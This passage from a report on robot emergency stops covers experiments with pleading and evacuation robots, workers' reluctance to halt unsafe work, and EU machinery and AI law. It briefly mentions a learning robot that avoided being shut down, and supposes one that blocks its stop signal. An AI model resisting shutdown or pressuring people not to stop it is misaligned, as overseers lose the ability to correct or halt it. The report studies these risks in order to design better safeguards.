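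The two experiments differed in many ways, but the instructions may explain why everyone complied in 2007 and 13 people left the robot on when it pleaded in 2018. Bartneck and colleagues told participants to switch the robot off, while Horstmann and colleagues only told them that they could. Horstmann and colleagues also mention an experiment in which every participant obeyed when told to destroy a small robot with a hammer. A clear rule to press the button may therefore overcome most people's reluctance, although participants in 2007 still took a long time to switch the robot off.

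Neither experiment put anyone in danger. A worker who sees an arm swinging towards a colleague has a strong reason to stop it that the students lacked, so the results don't show that 30% of workers would leave a robot running because it begged. But the plea added 5.3 seconds on average, and a haul truck at 60 km/h travels 88 m in that time, so even a fifth of that delay could matter.

An independent stop path keeps the robot's software from blocking the signal, but the robot can still influence the person who sends it. It can do this without any incentive to stay on, since people scripted the pleas in both experiments. A sensible precaution is to keep robots from speaking or gesturing when someone reaches for the stop. Useful information, such as whether the robot is holding a patient, should be visible all the time, perhaps as a light, because a person with a hand on the button has no time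 to judge whether a spoken warning is true.

More people had trouble with Nao's power button than with its plea. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed the experimenter's help, even though an instructor had shown them the button beforehand. A short press made the robot report its status, and people had to hold the button down to switch it off. An emergency stop requires one action, but a household robot may have only a power button like Nao's.

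### Following a robot that is wrong

People may also leave a robot running because they assume it knows what it is doing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided participants to a meeting room, and half of them saw it make mistakes on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and a fire alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot when it pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

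With so few participants, the true rate of people refusing to follow could still be about one in ten. The emergency itself seems to have made people more trusting. Computerworld (2016) reports that when the researchers removed the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

In follow-up tests, only errors the robot made during the emergency deterred people from following it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that some still followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. It also gives less worrying explanations: participants may have sensed that the fire wasn't real, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, argued in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to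 rely on robots when they should not.

The evacuation study measured whether people follow a robot, not whether they stop one, so it is only indirect evidence about emergency stops. But it suggests that a robot's history of faults won't necessarily make people quicker to intervene. A worker who sees a robot do something odd may think it has detected an obstacle she can't see. Her instructions should be to stop the robot first and then find out why it acted that way, at least where stopping is safe.

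### Permission to stop, and a cord that calls for help

Stop-work authority is a rule that anyone may halt work they think is unsafe, without asking permission or being penalized. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* describes it as open to any employee at any level, though US employers don't have to adopt it. It goes further than an emergency stop button because it also applies before a robot arm starts moving. For instance, a new technician can use it to keep an experienced colleague from entering a robot cell.

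Toyota built a related practice into its assembly lines with the andon cord, which runs along the line within the workers' reach. Suppose each car spends 60 seconds at a station, and after 20 seconds a worker notices that a bolt won't go in. She pulls the cord, which lights a lamp for her station and plays a tune. The line keeps moving while a team leader comes to help. If they fix the bolt within the remaining 40 seconds, the leader cancels the call and the line never stops. Otherwise, that section of the line stops when the car reaches the end of the station and restarts only after they solve the problem.

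An andon cord can't replace an emergency stop, because a worker whose sleeve has caught in the machinery can't wait 40 seconds. But the cord makes it easy to act on a doubt, because the worker is only asking for help and a needless pull may do no more than make the leader walk over. This works as long as the leader comes every time and doesn't complain about false alarms. A worker who gets a sarcastic reply will probably wait longer before pulling the cord again, and one who gets no response may stop using it.

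In a safe workplace, most stops should turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a stop costs $500 in lost production and can prevent an injury that would cost $500,000. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of injury is above 0.1% (500/500,000). If workers stop the robot at exactly that level of risk, 999 out of 1,000 stops will be false alarms.

A manager who sees the 999 false alarms might conclude that the workers are far too nervous. Suppose he reprimands them, and they then wait to press the button until the chance of an injury is 10%. Each time they don't press it when the chance is just under 10%, the plant saves $500 but accepts an expected loss of almost $50,000.

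These figures are invented, and they assume that the stop itself is harmless. Stopping a standing humanoid or a truck on a wet ramp may do harm, so it takes a higher risk to justify the stop. The plant should also fix the causes of repeated false alarms, such as a rattling gripper that makes people stop the arm every day.

### Why workers hold back

Most companies that researchers have studied let workers stop unsafe work. In 2010, the safety-training consultancy RAD Group surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. According to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), 97% said their company gave them this permission. Yet they intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw, and about a fifth of those interventions failed to stop the other person. Interventions therefore ended only about 31 of every 100 unsafe situations that workers noticed.

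When asked why they usually kept quiet, 24.6% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and 19.8% said it wouldn't make a difference. Both concerns seem justified, since people in the survey reacted defensively in 27% of interventions and angrily in 16%, and more than half later went back to the unsafe behaviour.

Respondents also misjudged each other. While 82% thought others usually worked unsafely to save effort, only 8% said this of themselves. Most said that when they worked unsafely, they usually hadn't realized it. A worker who treats a colleague as lazy may therefore provoke an argument when a warning would have been enough.

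The survey relies on people's own accounts, and RAD Group sells the kind of training that its article recommends. The survey's questions were also about correcting a colleague rather than stopping a machine. A stop button works whether or not the colleague agrees, so someone working near a robot has less reason to worry that intervening will make no difference, though the colleague may still be angry about the lost production.

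According to ISHN, RAD Group's Ragain later named other influences: pressure to produce, the urge to finish a task, deference to authority, and the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to speak up the more of them there are. Four colleagues standing around a faulty robot might each expect one of the others to press the button. Safety managers interviewed by Safety+Health add that workers fear punishment or know that another department will have to speed up to make up for the stop. Newcomers may also feel intimidated, according to *Stopping Unsafe Work Last Line of Defense* (Maurer, 2015). These reasons are plausible, but they come from practitioners' experience, and none of the practitioners measured how often each one keeps someone from stopping work.

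Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018). They concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as their individual willingness. Workers mentioned fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, and job security. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. Focus groups can't show how common each of these concerns is.

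Workers may not use their authority to stop work when managers want production to continue. Workers at the Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, where a fire broke out in August 2012, had this authority, but surveys found them reluctant to use it, according to East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond*, which summarizes a report by the US Chemical Safety Board. The board criticized Chevron's management for encouraging people to keep units running despite hazardous leaks. Supervisors at Ajin sent a similar message when they looked on as workers entered robot cells without lockout.

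The Chemical Safety Board recommended that California give refinery workers the authority to stop work they perceive as unsafe and keep it stopped until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes. A manager could then no longer end the stop just by disagreeing with the worker.

### A company where stopping was routine

Crews at one water utility often stopped jobs and thought little of it. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on three months the lead researcher spent there, accompanying six repair crews with ten operators. A crew stopped at least one job on more than half of the days he observed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They told the dispatcher what the job needed, and another crew took over. They didn't have to justify the decision.

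Operators usually handed over a job because another crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast the shift. They saw handing over as part of doing the job well, not as a decision about safety. Many of the handovers probably still made the work safer, because they brought in better equipment and kept tired people from staying on.

Written checklists had much less effect. Five of the six crews found checklist items they considered impossible to comply with, but carried on because any other crew would have faced the same problem. Havinga and colleagues saw only one checklist requirement lead to a stop. The job was beside a railway line and needed a rail observer, and the company could arrange one.

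Crews found it harder to stop when stopping created work or danger for others. If a crew left before finishing, someone had to refill the hole or leave it open as a danger to passers-by. When a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free, the crew usually kept going. Workers at the most remote depot mentioned these problems most often, because they were more likely to hear what had happened to the jobs they handed back.

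The study covers a single organization, and most of the stops did not involve an emergency. Its strength is that the researcher watched people work instead of asking them how willing they were to stop. It suggests that people stop more readily if they know how the work will get done afterwards. A warehouse could apply this to its palletizing robot by keeping a hand truck ready and agreeing on who will stack the sacks while the arm is stopped.

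Teaching people to be assertive seems less promising. According to Havinga and colleagues, some aviation courses made people more willing to challenge their superiors during training, but studies haven't found that the wider programmes improve safety. A stop-work policy that obliges workers to stop unsafe work can even harm them, because the company can blame them after an accident for having carried on.

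### Rules that make a stop easier to use

None of these studies tested a complete set of stop rules on robots. The table gives the best available support for five common ones.

| Rule | Support | Data or custom |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to justify a stop | Crews who owed no explanation stopped jobs often (Havinga and colleagues) | Data from one company |
| No blame for false stops | Employees often expect and meet anger when they intervene (EHS Today) | Data on the problem, not on the remedy |
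| Regular drills with the real button | Half the people who tried to switch off Nao needed several attempts (Horstmann and colleagues) | Data on the difficulty, not on drills |
| One agreed word or signal | Crane operators' stop signals | Custom |
| Somebody else decides on the restart | Stop-work programmes (Maurer) and mining practice | Custom |

Workers shouldn't have to justify a stop, but whoever responds can still ask what they saw and write it down so the plant learns what happened, as long as "I wasn't sure" is an acceptable answer. The no-blame rule needs one exception, for people who press the button as a joke or to get a longer break. Managers should need clear evidence before they apply the exception, because an honest mistake may look like a prank.

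A stop word is for people who can't reach a button. When anyone shouts "stop", whoever is closest to a button should press it without asking why. Words like "careful" or "hang on" leave that person unsure whether to press it. Colleagues should also avoid using the stop word for ordinary requests, such as stopping the arm after the next pallet. In a noisy hall, they need a hand signal as well. US rules for cranes on construction sites require the operator to obey a stop signal no matter who gives it. Shouting still takes time, since a second person has to hear it and react, so a stop word doesn't make up for a badly placed button.

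A drill can take five minutes. While the robot runs without a load and with nobody near it, a supervisor gives an unexpected signal and a worker has to stop the robot. Someone records how long she took and whether she went to the right button. Doing this once a month with a different button each time also tests the circuit. Cleaners and temporary staff should take part too, because they may be the only people around when something goes wrong. The drills take an hour a year, which is worthwhile even if they help only a little.

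According to Maurer, stop-work programmes usually name a person who decides when work resumes, and they tell those affected what has changed before they go back. Choosing someone other than the operator makes sense because an operator who is behind on her quota has a reason to decide that the robot is fine. Mines go further and keep a truck stopped until everyone who stopped it has cleared the stop.

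Requiring a separate decision to restart a robot can also discourage people from stopping it. If the only person authorized to restart it needs 20 minutes to arrive, everyone on the line knows that pressing the button will halt production for at least that long. A plant should therefore authorize several people on every shift, including at least one who isn't responsible for that line's output.

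## European Union law: the stop that autonomous machines must have

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a new robot in the European Union will have to meet detailed rules on how people can stop it. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first version gave the date as 14 January because of a miscalculation that was later corrected. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the old directive before the changeover.

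The stop rules are in Annex III, which lists the health and safety requirements for manufacturers. These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

The definition of machinery includes factory arms, walking robots, driverless mining trucks and industrial humanoids. Robotaxis are exempt if they fall under the EU's approval law for motor vehicles. At trade fairs, companies may display non-compliant robots if a visible sign makes this clear. They must still protect people during demonstrations, but a robot like the one that thrashed on the floor in Beijing could appear at a European fair without a compliant emergency stop.

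### What the emergency stop has to do

Section 1.2.4.3 requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode, including when a technician is testing a robot arm at low speed with the gate open. As in ISO's standard, the button has to stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, releasing it must not restart the machine, and the device is only a backup to other safeguards.

Section 1.2.4.4 adds that the stop controls must halt connected equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. Under this rule, a manufacturer would find it hard to defend the production line where Wanda Holbrook died, because each button stopped the robots in only one zone.

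The law doesn't require an emergency stop on portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand. It also exempts machines on which the stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures that the danger requires. A slow conveyor might be exempt, for example, if its ordinary stop button halts it just as fast.

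The maker of a humanoid shouldn't be able to use the second exception just because cutting the power makes the robot fall. A stop that lets the robot kneel first does lessen the risk. Section 1.2.4.3 supports that design, since it requires the device to stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and to trigger protective movements where necessary.

Another section is harder for humanoids to satisfy because it requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over during any action that involves them, and a humanoid without power isn't. Its maker would probably have to rely on the allowance for the state of the art, at least until ISO 25785-1 sets out what is achievable.

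### Power cuts, lost signals and machines that learn

Under section 1.2.6, losing or regaining power or a network connection must not lead to a dangerous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and the failure must not prevent it from stopping once someone has given the stop command. The collision at Christmas Creek would be an example of the danger from a returning connection, if the driverless truck there did reverse into a parked one after the Wi-Fi came back.

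A robot doesn't always have to stop when it loses its network, as long as it remains safe without it. Section 3.3.3 is stricter about remote-controlled machines. They have to stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

- the driver loses control
- the machine receives a stop signal
- the system detects a fault in one of its safety-related parts
- no validation signal arrives within a specified time

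The last of these is a loss-of-signal stop like Spot's. The Regulation gives no figure for the specified time. Spot's maximum timeout of more than 18 hours might satisfy the literal wording, but it would hardly satisfy the manufacturer's general duty to minimize risks.

This rule may apply to the same robot only some of the time. Spot is remote-controlled when an operator steers it from a tablet, but it probably counts as autonomous mobile machinery when it repeats a recorded route by itself. Such machinery ensures its own essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement, and Section 3.3.3 doesn't require a validation signal for it.

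Section 1.2.1 covers control systems, including those with "self-evolving behaviour", such as a robot that changes how it moves as it learns. Such a machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available to the authorities for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

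Other parts of section 1.2.1 apply whether or not a machine learns. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to danger, and nothing may impede automatic or manual stopping. A robot that learned to block its stop signal would clearly violate this section. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot, which learned to avoid being shut down, probably would not, because its off switch still works. The Regulation does not address whether a robot has a reason to avoid being stopped.

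Annex III has no general requirement for an independent stop path. It requires that faults and logic errors in the control system not lead to dangerous situations, which is hard to achieve if the stop command passes through the same software as everything else. The clearest requirement for independence is in section 3.3.3, under which a self-propelled machine must, where safety requires it, have a second stopping device with a fully independent control in case the main one fails. But the section describes these as devices for a driver, which an autonomous machine doesn't have.

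### Can the supervisor always stop the machine?

An autonomous mobile machine has a supervisor instead, "where relevant". Under section 3.2.4, the supervisor receives information and alerts from a distance and can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

The section also lets the function allow "those actions" only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Stopping is one of those actions. Read literally, the rule would therefore disable her stop button when she loses sight of the machine.

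Suppose a driverless forklift is operating in a warehouse at night, and dust has covered the camera. A cleaner phones the supervisor to report that the forklift is dragging a cable wrapped around a colleague's leg. The front scanner detects nothing because the colleague is behind the forklift. The supervisor presses "stop", but the software rejects the command because she can't see the forklift.

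| Supervisor's view | Protective devices | Remote stop, read literally | Would another rule stop the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Working | Allowed | Not necessarily, but she can stop it |
| Available | Failed | Blocked | Yes, because failed protective devices must trigger a stop |
| Lost | Working | Blocked | Only if losing the view makes the supervisory function inactive |
| Lost | Failed | Blocked | Yes, because failed protective devices must trigger a stop |

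The forklift is in the third row. If losing the view makes the supervisory function inactive, the forklift should stop by itself and the supervisor doesn't need the button. The Regulation partly supports this reading, because an active function has to give her a complete and accurate view. But it also defines the function as "non permanent" surveillance, which may only mean that she can look away while the video link must stay up. Even then, a dusty lens can leave her with a working link and no usable picture, and the forklift would have to detect the dust to stop by itself.

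The restriction makes sense for starting or moving a machine, because someone may be standing behind it. It makes much less sense for stopping a machine, although stopping it without seeing it can also do harm, for example by leaving a truck across a railway line. The rule that nothing may impede manual stopping also counts against the literal reading, though a manufacturer could reply that the supervisory function has its own, more specific rule. Read literally, the sentence requires disabling a stop button, but legislators probably didn't intend that.

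Official guidance could settle the question. The European Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) discussed a guide to the Regulation in April and planned to approve it in writing, possibly chapter by chapter. IBF Solutions expects publication in the fourth quarter of 2026 and warns that the wording of the draft chapters may change. The final guide can't amend the law, and a court could read section 3.2.4 differently.

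Technical standards may not settle it soon either. According to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by the construction-equipment industry's association, the Commission is checking existing standards for gaps on subjects such as autonomous behaviour and plans to accept incomplete standards with restrictions. The network-equipment maker HMS Networks describes the supervisory function as a way to stop mobile machinery remotely and safely, but a vendor's description has no legal authority.

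Until there is an official answer, manufacturers can build machines that satisfy both readings. The machine should stop automatically whenever the supervisor's view or a protective device fails, so nobody needs a remote stop that the law might forbid. The control room should also have a separate emergency stop outside the supervisory function, because section 3.2.4 restricts only that function.

Automatic stops reduce production somewhat. If each of 20 warehouse robots loses its video link twice in an eight-hour shift, and each stop lasts three minutes, the fleet loses two of its 160 robot-hours, or 1.25%. This loss is reasonable, and better cameras would reduce it.

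### A bystander facing a moving robot

A passer-by may have no stop button to press, even if the supervisor has one, because section 3.3.3 states that the emergency stop rules in section 1.2.4 do not apply to the "travelling function". A wheeled robot with an arm therefore needs an emergency stop for the arm but not for the wheels. This exemption is in its own paragraph between the rules for remote-controlled machines and those for autonomous ones, so it probably applies to both.

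The exemption makes sense for a machine with a driver, who already has a brake. On a slope, a button that cut all power could also disable the power steering. But the exemption also removes the requirement for a button on a robot without a driver, where nobody on the spot has a brake.

| Person | Means of stopping the machine's travel |
|---|---|
| Driver | Main stopping device, plus an independent emergency device where safety requires it |
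| Person steering by remote control | Stop signal, plus an automatic stop if the validation signal is missing |
| Supervisor of an autonomous machine | Remote stop, possibly only while she can see the machine and its protective devices work |
| Bystander | No control; depends on barriers or on the machine's sensors |

An autonomous machine must travel inside an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. But if the sensors miss somebody, a colleague who notices can do little more than phone the control room while the robot keeps moving, or step in front of it and hope that the sensors detect her. Stepping in front is dangerous if a sensor fault is the reason the robot hasn't stopped.

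The Regulation calls anyone in a danger zone an "exposed person" and requires manufacturers to protect such people. In general, if the operator can't check that the danger zone is clear and the machine can't prevent itself from starting while someone is there, the machine must give a warning before it starts. Exposed people must then have time to leave or to prevent the start. For mobile machinery, however, this rule applies only to reversing.

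The Regulation may cover delivery robots on pavements even less. According to its recitals, which explain its purpose, it applies to road vehicles that no other EU law covers, but not to the risks of travelling on public roads. If a pavement counts as part of a public road, a collision with a pedestrian might fall under traffic law instead.

The travel exemption doesn't forbid a better stop. A manufacturer can connect the arm's emergency stop to the wheels as well, and its risk assessment may require this. A button on each side would be sensible for a slow warehouse robot. For a haul truck, portable transmitters like those used in mines are a better solution, although Annex III doesn't mention them.

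### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The rule has no exemption for travel, so it would cover a moving robot. But the "similar procedure" might be a command that passes through the software it is meant to stop, and Article 14 doesn't require the stop to stay engaged until someone resets it. It also gives control of the stop to the assigned overseers, not to bystanders.

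*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI and moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply. As a result, Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What starts to apply |
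|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation and its stop rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as toys |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

New robots may therefore be on sale under the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before its AI requirements apply. During that time, manufacturers must still meet the existing rules on emergency stops, control systems and learning machines.

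The new requirements will cover AI systems that the law classes as high-risk because they are safety components or are themselves machinery. These would probably include software that detects people so that a robot can stop. Software meant only for automation or convenience has no safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people. The rules might therefore cover a language model that controls a humanoid's arms but not one that chooses which box to fetch.

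KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that works on occupational safety standards, describes the transfer of machinery as a change that came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The digital-rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus deal* that the transfer pushes AI in machinery away from the AI Act's general rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational safety organization, says the aim is to reorganize the duties, not abolish them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

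The transfer could improve the law on emergency stops, because the Machinery Regulation already has precise rules on latching and resetting, which Article 14 lacks. If the Commission requires a stop for AI-controlled machines and leaves out the exemption for travel, a driverless robot could need a stop that halts its wheels as well as its arm.

The Commission also has to evaluate the Machinery Regulation, including Annex III, by 20 July 2028, and may propose amendments. Amendments could limit the conditions in section 3.2.4 to starting and moving a machine, so that a supervisor can always stop it. They could also require autonomous machines to have a control that stops their travel and that people nearby can reach safely.
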